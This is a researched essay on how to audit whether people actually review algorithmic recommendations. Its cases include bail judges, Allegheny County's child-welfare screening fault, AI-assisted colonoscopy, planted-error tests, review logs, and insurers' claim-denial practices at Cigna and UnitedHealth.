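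*The Human Factor* (2021), another study of the ICE tool, found that the political context affected how often officers dissented from the tool's risk scores. This also suggests that officers were considering more than the scores. To separate obedience to management from deference to software, we would need to study an office where management announced a stricter policy and left the tool alone, or changed the tool without any sign that policy had changed.

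Which explanation is right makes little difference to the person in detention, but it affects how to fix the problem. Teaching officers about the limits of algorithms will not do much if the officers are following orders.

### Judges before an election

The pressure on decision-makers can also change while the tool stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) examined what happened when bail judges faced competitive elections. Their online appendix describes 38,953 cases that 55 judges heard between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for re-election in 2017, and the other 38 were the comparison group.

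Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Over the whole period, judges on the ballot and judges not on it both overrode 23% of recommendations, so an auditor who compared only these averages would have missed the change.

An approaching election raises the penalty for going against the advice, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because an opponent can campaign on any crime that follows a release. The election does not make the risk score more accurate, so at least some of the extra agreement seems unrelated to how well the tool predicts. Judges may still have had good reasons for agreeing at other times.

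The election may have made judges harsher in general without making them more deferential. They would then detain more people whatever the tool recommended, and some of those extra detentions would look like agreement with the tool. An analyst could test this by measuring the jump in detention at the score threshold before and after the election. The jump should grow if judges were giving more weight to the recommendation, whereas general harshness alone should raise detention on both sides of the threshold.

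Angelova and colleagues found little change in pretrial misconduct, and conclude that this kind of public scrutiny will not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. But a small improvement would be hard to detect with 17 judges over a few months. For example, if judges detained 5 more defendants in every 100 before the election, and 15% of those people would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, misconduct would fall by only 0.75 percentage points. The study gives no sign that the extra agreement improved decisions, but it cannot rule out a benefit.

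### Taking the tool away

An auditor can also remove the tool and see whether reviewers still decide well without it. This tests their ability more than their deference. Reviewers who can no longer judge a case by themselves are unlikely to catch many of the tool's errors, however conscientious they are. But reviewers can keep the ability and never use it, so a good result does not show that they check the tool's advice when they have it.

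The test requires a way to measure how good decisions are and a record of how good they were before the tool arrived. Both are available for colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

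Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. Once the AI was introduced, it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

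| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had come to rely too heavily on the software and were less motivated, focused and responsible when it was off.

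The doctors were also much busier. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says fatigue or lack of time could explain the lower rate. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

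The results with AI on give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before any of them had AI. If they had merely become dependent on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Doctors may also have been looking less carefully on all days, or the drop from 28.4% may be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unassisted group have already become worse at working alone.

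The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, which might have shown how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. At one of them, the rate dropped by about 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Part of that drop may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

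van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, accept the result but call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, which becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

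A later trial in Norway did not show the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 29.7% before, 31.5% with AI and 30.0% afterwards.

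The Polish study tested doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. But the six experienced doctors in their trial found no more polyps with AI than before, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their results are also imprecise. Their detection rate went from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after it, but the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The seven less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

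Okumura and colleagues reached a similar result over three years at a single Japanese centre. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it, matched for similar patients, and found that detection without AI did not decline. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, and suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team attributes the difference mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. That may be right, but then the matching did not make the two groups alike, which would also weaken the evidence that doctors kept their skills.

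A benefits office could run its own withdrawal test by hiding the score on randomly chosen days and having a second team recheck a sample of claims from days with and without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals do something similar by measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. The office should start rechecking claims before the tool arrives. Otherwise, if staff do badly without the score a year later, nobody will know whether they did better before they had it.

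## What people do when the advice is wrong or assigned at random

Taking a tool away shows how well people decide without it, but to learn how they respond to its advice, an auditor has to change the advice for reasons unrelated to the case. Suppose the benefits office tossed a coin for each of 1,000 claims, and the screen showed "investigate" for heads and "pay" for tails. The two groups of claims would differ only in the word on the screen. If caseworkers investigated 300 of the 500 claims marked "investigate" and 200 of the 500 marked "pay", influence would be 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Agreement that comes from reading the file doesn't raise this figure, because the coin toss is unrelated to the file.

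Known errors allow a second measurement. An auditor who knows which recommendations are wrong can calculate error detection, which an ordinary log doesn't allow.

Offices cannot ethically give their staff random advice about real families, so researchers have instead used a software fault, a pair of equally good models, and trials that show the advice in some cases and hide it in others.

### The scoring fault in Allegheny County

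In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected call a hotline. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records such as those on past welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. For each child, it predicts whether someone will call about the child again and whether the county will remove the child from home. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees only the highest score given to any child in the report.

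If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The worker can still screen the report out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that live database queries had been giving the model zeros where the records held other values, so many of the scores on the workers' screens were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the original and recalculated scores with the workers' decisions. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals. Each referral is one call, however many children it concerns.

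The tool did change workers' decisions. They still screened in about 45% of referrals, probably because the county could investigate only so many, but they chose different ones. Among referrals whose corrected score put them in the mandatory group, the share screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

| Referrals after the tool arrived | Screened in |
|---|---|
| All those shown as mandatory | 66% |
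| Those wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, corrected score higher | Nearly 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Workers and their supervisors screened out a third of the "mandatory" referrals, so the flag was not binding. They overrode 43% of the wrong flags, compared with 34% of all flags. The comparison is more striking among referrals with middling scores, where workers who followed the displayed score would have screened in the same share whether or not it was too low. Investigators later accepted for county services more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

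### What the workers could see besides the score

This pattern could appear even if no worker noticed a wrong score. A family with a displayed score of 13 and a corrected score of 18 has a more worrying record than a family with 13 on both. A worker who listened to the call, read the records and ignored the score would screen in the first family more often. Workers had already screened in more of the high-risk referrals before the tool existed. The results are therefore good evidence that workers used information other than the score, but weaker evidence that they spotted errors in it.

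The workers were also well placed to do without the score. They could still see the county's raw records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were wrong. Many had learned the job before the tool arrived and knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who joined later would do as well. Researchers have since interviewed the county's workers about how they use the score.

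The corrected score is what the model would have produced from the right inputs. It can still be wrong about a family, so a worker who departs from it may be right. Some of the corrections also used facts that emerged after the call, such as who the alleged abuser was. Whether investigators accepted a family for services is a better measure, but it is available only for families whom workers chose to investigate, which is the selective labels problem again.

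Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the fault in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, and found that the errors were not random, since they could partly predict the size of an error from the features of the case. This makes the fault a poorer substitute for random assignment, because families with wrong scores may have differed in other ways from families with right ones.

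According to counts in the longer paper, 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the mandatory flag appeared without it, while only 41 of the other 8,097 carried it by mistake. The 57% in the table therefore seems to rest on about 41 referrals, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 72%. Error detection for the flag is about 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, which is too wide to tell whether the workers were quite good or no good at catching wrong flags.

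The missing flags are more informative because there were so many. Workers screened in about the same share of the highest-risk referrals whether or not the flag appeared. The share for the whole group rose from 65% to 77% in this version of the data after the tool arrived, so the flag cannot explain most of the rise. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these referrals still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool's arrival may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history.

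There is a hint of automation bias among the 41. The odds that a worker screened in a wrongly flagged referral were about 2.4 times the odds for a similar referral with a correct score and no flag. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50, which falls short of the researchers' stricter standard. The wrongly flagged referrals also seemed less likely to lead to services. Workers could show this bias and still override wrong flags more often than right ones, because a worker may resist a wrong flag on some families but investigate others she would have left alone without the flag.

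The Allegheny workers showed no clear difference in how closely they followed the tool for Black children and for other children. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' responses to a single statewide recommendation left a racial gap in bail.

### Two admissions models and one score

Researchers cannot repeat a software fault on purpose. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found a way to randomise scores on real cases without showing anyone a score they believed to be worse. They worked with a highly selective American university that had stopped requiring standardised test scores, so its admissions officers had lost a familiar piece of evidence.

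The researchers built two models to predict who would be admitted. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information from the application, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. They were about equally accurate overall but often made different predictions for the same applicant. For each of 19,545 applications, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

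The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. Someone might have scored 7 on one model and 5 on the other, and chance decided which number the officers saw. Lee and colleagues call the effect of that choice algorithmic sensitivity:

Algorithmic sensitivity = P(admitted if officers see the higher score) − P(admitted if officers see the lower score)

This measures influence, using two scores instead of two recommendations. It requires no view about who deserved a place, so it suits decisions with no agreed right answer. For the same reason, it cannot measure whether people detect errors.

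Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores fed into decisions, but the same pattern would appear if officers never looked at them, because the models had learned to predict officers' decisions. The random draw is a better test. Showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 and a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 1.1 points.

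Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of 1.1 percentage points, the upper bound on the effect, would raise an applicant's chance by more than a quarter. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out substantial sensitivity to the score. The experiment does show that the score did not settle the decision for most people, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to a rejected applicant.

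If officers were giving weight to the score, a bigger gap between the two models' scores should have had a bigger effect. In the paper's breakdown by gap, the signs for half of the applicants appear to be reversed, judging by the admission rates printed beside them, so the comparisons here use those rates. Where the models differed by three points, about 4.0% of applicants were admitted when the higher score was displayed and 1.6% when the lower score was. Where they differed by five points, 0.4% were admitted with the higher score displayed and 4.7% with the lower. The three-point difference is larger than chance usually produces, but it seems unlikely that officers would be swayed by a three-point gap and put off by a five-point one. The five-point comparison involves only 462 applicants.

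The officers also had little to defer to, because the score came with no recommendation or threshold. The university described it as a rough signal to help them decide which files to read first. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have considered it but ignored small differences. The result is therefore little evidence of how people behave in an office where a score of 60 means "investigate".

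### Showing or hiding the bail score

The tool in the Dane County bail trial was the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. As the first section described, showing the judge the printout in half of the cases hardly changed the overall rate of release without cash bail.

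In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge became harsher where the tool recommended cash bail and perhaps slightly more lenient where it did not, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the average. The extra agreement did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

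*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial of the same tool, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges decided without a hearing. They logged into an online system, read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and could search the defendant's record. They also saw the tool's output for a random half of defendants. The table shows how often judges decided as the tool recommended in each trial, calculated from the published tables.

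| Trial and recommendation | Matched it when hidden | Matched it when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, release without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County, cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah, release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah, anything stricter | 85% | 84% |

The two large changes, each about 8 points, occurred where judges would otherwise have disagreed with the tool most. The Wisconsin judge was more lenient than the tool, and the Utah judges were much harsher. Where judges already agreed with the advice 85% of the time, showing it to them could not raise agreement much. In Utah, the recommendation to release changed about one in ten of the decisions that would have gone against it. Judges there still required cash bail from about 72% of the people the tool would have released, so the advice was far from binding. This pattern fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that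 risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

In these trials, the same judge sees the tool's advice in some cases and not in others, and analysts assume that what the judge saw in earlier cases doesn't affect later decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* gives several reasons to doubt this. A judge who likes to treat similar defendants alike may ignore advice that arrives for only half of them. Or the judge may learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply it to everyone. Decisions made with and without the advice would then look alike, even though the tool had changed both.

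A trial that shows a tool's advice in only some cases can understate the tool's effect if judges follow the advice more often when they see it more often. Suppose a judge's own decision would differ from the tool's in 30% of cases. When the judge sees the advice in one of those cases, the chance of following it is 0.2, plus 0.4 times the share of all cases in which advice appears. In a trial that shows it in half of the cases, the judge gives way in 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of disagreements, and the tool changes 12% of the decisions it accompanies. If the court then shows the advice in every case, the judge gives way in 60% of disagreements and the tool changes 18% of decisions, so the trial understated the effect by a third.

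A trial that shows judges half of the "high risk" warnings can also overstate the effect of showing them all, because judges may act on only so many warnings before they start to ignore them.

Imai and colleagues found no significant sign of spillover from one case to the next in the Dane County data. But their test reshuffled the order in which the judge saw the printouts and kept the share of cases with a printout at one half, so it could not detect a change that depends on that share. Utah's trial kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest, which doesn't solve this problem either, because the judges still saw defendants from both groups.

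The remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, for example by showing some judges the advice every time and others never. This requires many judges, but the Dane County trial had only one. The paper's evidence that exposure matters comes from a model and simulated decisions, so nobody yet knows how large the problem is in a real court.

### A heart-sound tool that kept getting worse

The bail trials used a tool whose quality stayed the same. Testing whether people respond to a tool's reliability requires making the tool worse while they are using it, which is only safe in a laboratory. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Each listened to 40 recorded heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice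 from an AI tool.

The researchers told the physicians that the tool had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10. Half of the physicians saw the advice before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the advice and answered again, as in the judge-advisor experiments.

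The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and the question had only two answers, so physicians were right only when they overrode the tool. They therefore overrode 58% of the wrong advice and agreed with 42% of it.

Some of that 42% would have been wrong anyway. But in the group that answered before seeing the advice, the accuracy of those first answers stayed about the same through all four blocks, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings can explain the decline. From the second block on, physicians did worse with the tool than they probably would have done alone, judging by those first answers.

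It is tempting to read the fall in accuracy as proof that the physicians did not respond to the tool's decline. It doesn't settle the matter. In the first section's notation (q for the tool's accuracy, c for the share of errors caught, f for the share of right answers reversed):

Accuracy after review = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c

In the last block q is 0, so c is 0.58. If c was also 0.58 in the first block, where q was 0.9, then f must have been about 0.16 to give an accuracy of 81%. A physician who caught 58% of errors and reversed 16% of right answers throughout would therefore have produced both accuracy figures. But the figures would also fit a physician who caught few errors at first and more later. Each physician saw only one wrong recommendation in the first block, so the trial could hardly measure whether the share of errors caught had changed.

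Other results suggest that any response was too small. Once the tool was right only half the time on a two-way question, its advice was no better than a coin toss and the physicians should have ignored it, but it still lowered their accuracy. Their average trust in the tool slipped from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In questioning afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the tool had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes, even though the picture of the heartbeat did not match the sound in the last block.

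Answering before seeing the advice did not protect the physicians. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves faster than they doubted the tool. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell even though those answers were no worse than before.

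The test was harsh in some ways. Most failures in a hospital don't involve a rapid drop to zero accuracy, and the physicians had no patient to examine. They had also been told that the tool was 96% accurate, and the procedure did not include feedback on which answers had been right. In the terms of the first section, some of the blame belongs to whoever supplied the 96% figure and never updated it. Still, the physicians knew they were in a study and could hear the evidence through their headphones.

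Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment in which 292 people worked on a prediction task and could choose a recommendation from an algorithm or from another participant. Some could adjust the recommendation and others had to accept it. Those who could adjust it were less likely to do so when it was least accurate, so allowing adjustments lowered accuracy. It also raised the share of choices in favour of the algorithm by 7 percentage points. An office that adds human review to reassure people may succeed in reassuring them but make its decisions less accurate. However, these were online participants doing an unfamiliar task, and Allegheny's workers did much better with real calls and full records.

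### Planting errors on purpose

An office can run a version of the heart-sound trial on its own staff by secretly adding wrong recommendations to their queue. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a blog post about the trial, Neely (2026) proposes this as a routine check for any executive who claims that people oversee a system.

In the benefits office, a test team would take closed claims for which it knows the right answer and remove the names. It would change the recommendation on some of them from "pay" to "investigate" or the reverse, then mix them all with the day's work. The team needs the unchanged claims to measure how often staff override correct recommendations, which it must know to calculate error detection. It should plant errors in both directions, because staff who fear blame may catch every false claim marked "pay" but accept "investigate" for honest claimants.

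The result depends largely on which errors the office chooses. Reviewers can't catch an error if nothing in the file contradicts the recommendation, so it is unfair to count it as a miss. Almost everybody will catch a glaring error, such as a dead claimant with a new job, so the office will learn nothing from it about ordinary mistakes. The best errors to use are copies of ones the tool has already made, or of a plausible fault like Allegheny's zeros.

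The test should also use the screen staff normally use. The experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* put deliberate mistakes into a simulation of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. The simulated screen has one button to validate the computed level and another to modify it, so people never have to state a judgment of their own. The researchers suspect this makes people more likely to comply. A test that asked staff to write out their reasons would measure a more careful review than the office normally gets.

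Planted errors are harmless only if they can't reach a real person. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would be unethical to run a randomised trial of wrong scores on live child-welfare calls, and the same is true of bail and emergency medicine. Closed or invented cases avoid this risk. If the office has to use a live claim, the test team must stop the decision before it takes effect, and even a delayed payment can hurt someone who needs it for rent. The admissions experiment avoided most of this difficulty by choosing between two defensible scores, but that design can't test whether people notice errors.

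Staff also deserve fair treatment. The office can tell them that it plants errors without identifying them. This will probably make staff more careful, so the results may look slightly better than normal practice, but staff who discover a secret test will have good reason to distrust the next one. Managers should also be slow to judge individuals. If a caseworker catches three of five planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

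### How many errors a test needs

Planting also solves a problem of numbers. Suppose reviewers catch about 60% of errors and the office wants to know the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of errors it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

A test team can plant 92 errors in a few weeks. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, it would take about 9,200 cases for that many errors to occur on their own, or nine months in an office that closes 1,000 claims a month. The tool or the staff might change in that time, and somebody would have to recheck all 9,200 claims to find the wrong recommendations.

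Planting 92 errors among 3,000 ordinary claims, which already contain about 30, raises the tool's error rate from 1% to nearly 4%. Reviewers who see mistakes four times as often may start looking for them. If the team plants only 10 a month, the rate is about 2%, but the test again takes nine months, though without the 9,200 rechecks.

The figure of 92 is also valid only if each catch or miss is independent of the others. If one careless caseworker handles half of the planted claims, the result will reflect her work more than the office's, so the team should spread the claims across the staff. Narrowing the margin from 10 points to 5 raises the number of planted errors needed to about 370.

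Testing responsiveness requires measuring the catch rate twice, before and after the tool gets worse. With 92 errors in each measurement, the margin of error on the difference between two catch rates near 60% is about 14 percentage points. A test of that size could easily miss a rise in reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 70% after the office warned them about a fault.

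## Records of how each case was reviewed, and how courts and regulators use them

Planted errors test how staff review new cases. They don't help a claimant whose benefit the office stopped last year, because nobody can rerun her case with different advice on the screen. She can ask for the audit trail, a time-stamped record of what appeared on the caseworker's screen and what the caseworker opened, changed and approved. Courts and regulators also rely on such records, along with memos, staff targets and testimony.

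### What a log can show about a review

Review time is the easiest thing to log. If a caseworker approves a recommendation four seconds after opening a 12-page file, she hasn't read the pages. That matters only if the case needed reading, since she may be able to properly reject an unsigned claim in four seconds. A long review time proves even less, because she may have left the file open while she was at lunch.

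An average review time can hide claims that got almost no review. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each of 90 claims and 58 minutes on each of the other 10. Her average is about six minutes, so she appears to have given every claim a reasonable look. An auditor should examine the full distribution of review times and check whether she slows down when the documents conflict with the recommendation.

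A log can also list which documents the reviewer opened, and whether she opened them before or after the score appeared. If she read the payslips first, she had a chance to form her own view. If she saw the score first, she may have searched the file for evidence to support it, though an honest check would produce the same clicks. The log doesn't record what she learned from a phone call or a colleague. It is most useful when a document contradicts the recommendation. If an employer's letter explains a gap in the payslips and she never opened it, she can't have considered the letter when she decided to investigate.

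Editing the tool's inputs can make disagreement look like agreement. For example, a caseworker might change an entry that lists a claimant as unemployed, see the score fall from 71 to 52, and accept the new recommendation to pay. The final record shows that she followed the tool, although she rejected its first answer. A log that keeps both versions would reveal this, but only the evidence behind the change would show whether she fixed a mistake or altered a doubtful entry to get the result she wanted.

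Many systems require written reasons only when somebody departs from the advice, so agreement leaves no explanation. Where staff must explain every decision, the same sentence in 300 files may mean that nobody thought about them, or that 300 claims lacked the same document. Wording specific to one case isn't conclusive either, since a reviewer can write it after the decision or have software draft it. Reasons that include relevant facts the tool did not have, such as something the claimant said in an interview, are better evidence that the reviewer considered the case.

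The approver's name shows who had authority over the decision but gives little information about who assessed the case. One employee often prepares a case and another signs it, so the log needs both names and the time each spent. If the office requires a supervisor's approval for overrides but not for agreement, as Allegheny County did for its mandatory flag, that rule is itself evidence that disagreeing is harder than agreeing.

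### Recording a view before the advice appears

None of these entries shows what the caseworker would have decided without the tool. To record that, the software has to hide the score until she enters a provisional decision, then time-stamp and lock that decision before it displays the advice. The log then contains the provisional decision, the advice and the final decision, so they can be compared as in the judge-advisor experiments.

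Suppose two offices each followed 988 of 1,000 recommendations. In the first, caseworkers' provisional decisions differed from the advice in 120 claims, and they switched to the advice in 108 of those (90%). In the second, provisional decisions differed from the advice in only 12 claims, and nobody switched. Records of provisional decisions show this difference in how often staff gave way, which the totals alone do not.

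Caseworkers must not learn the advice before they enter a provisional decision, for example from a queue called "high risk". They must also take that decision seriously. If they always enter "pay" because they know they can change it, their switches after seeing the advice don't show its influence. The extra step may also prompt a review that would not otherwise happen. To check for this, the office could require the step for a random sample of claims and compare the final decisions with those on the rest. If the two groups differ, staff are not giving ordinary claims the same review. A cheaper check is to have a colleague decide a sample of claims without seeing the score, though this measures the colleague's judgment and not what the original caseworker would have done.

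### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure for review time comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. In a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the diagnosis code on a bill is on Cigna's list of accepted codes for that test or treatment. Former employees told ProPublica that claims without a match went to medical directors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 in about 10 seconds. One medical director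 rejected about 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average of 1.2 seconds each.

Here, unusually, the review time alone comes close to settling whether the algorithm was binding. Nobody can open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, let alone compare it with a coverage policy, so the doctors could not have based their agreement with the denial on their own review of the patient.

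A planning document from 2014 gives more evidence of the PxDx list's influence on decisions. Cigna was then paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead the company to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. The reporting doesn't explain how they reached the estimate, so they may have allowed for some claims that doctors would approve anyway. But they still expected the new listing to change thousands of decisions, even though the patients' conditions would be the same as before.

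Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The label makes no difference here, because the software sorts claims for a person who has the formal power to decide otherwise.

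In its fuller reply, Cigna says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and results in denials of less than 1% of all claims. The review takes place after treatment, and a doctor can resubmit a claim with a different code. Cigna also says that medical directors review the claims where codes don't match. The 94% figure is not evidence of how they review them, because the claims paid automatically never reach a director. For the claims that do, the reply gives neither a review time nor the number that directors decided to pay.

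Cigna might still defend signing denials without reading the files. A simple rule for cheap tests could be accurate enough that opening every file would waste money, and the tool's record would then justify agreeing with it. To support this defense, Cigna would need to open a random sample of denied claims and publish how many it should have paid. Appeals are a poor substitute because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

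One appeal shows what the list could miss. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second refusal gave a specific reason drawn from his records, so it was not boilerplate, but it would have required him to prove a deficiency before having the test that could detect it.

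Time targets can affect slower decisions too. In early 2022, Cigna's internal dashboards allotted four minutes to a request for approval in advance and four and a half to a hospital discharge decision, according to a ProPublica follow-up reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. A doctor named Day recalled colleagues objecting that they could not do the work well in four minutes. If a file takes 12 minutes to read, a four-minute target is evidence that the company did not plan for anyone to read it, although doctors may have exceeded the target.

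Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They claimed that Cigna broke a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, and Cigna called the suit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist. Cigna was still fighting the case in late September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who became a critic of the industry.

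### UnitedHealth's target for agreement

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home rehabilitation for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

Reporters at STAT, a health news outlet, found that naviHealth had told staff how closely to follow those estimates. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, then narrowed it to 1%. The article also reports that naviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer. The Online Journalism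 Awards' entry for the series, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target and reports that employees who did not stick to the predictions could lose their jobs.

The word "overall" matters because a target for the total leaves some room for a long stay, which a short stay for another patient can offset. If the target applied to each patient, it would not allow even one extra day, since one per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours.

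Even an overall target is stronger evidence of deference than high agreement alone. If stays came within 1% of the predictions and nobody had set a target, the tool might just be very accurate. A target backed by the threat of dismissal gives staff a reason to agree with the tool even if it becomes less accurate. Suppose the tool predicts an average of 20 days for 500 patients, or 10,000 days in all, but sicker patients begin to arrive and the average need rises to 22 days. Staff who followed their own judgment would approve 11,000 days. Staff who met the target could approve at most 10,100, so they could not fully correct for the tool's error, and patients would get 900 fewer days than they needed.

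A company could set such a target for a better reason, such as finding that staff kept patients in nursing homes too long. It would then need to keep checking that the predictions were right. A target shows only what managers wanted. To find out whether staff obeyed it, an analyst could compare stays in the months before and after the company tightened the target from 3% to 1%. If stays moved closer to the predictions while the tool and the patients remained the same, more accurate predictions can't explain the change.

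UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. It gives more detail in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that relies on declarations from its own staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, apparently mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, one of about 122 physicians decides. The filing says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

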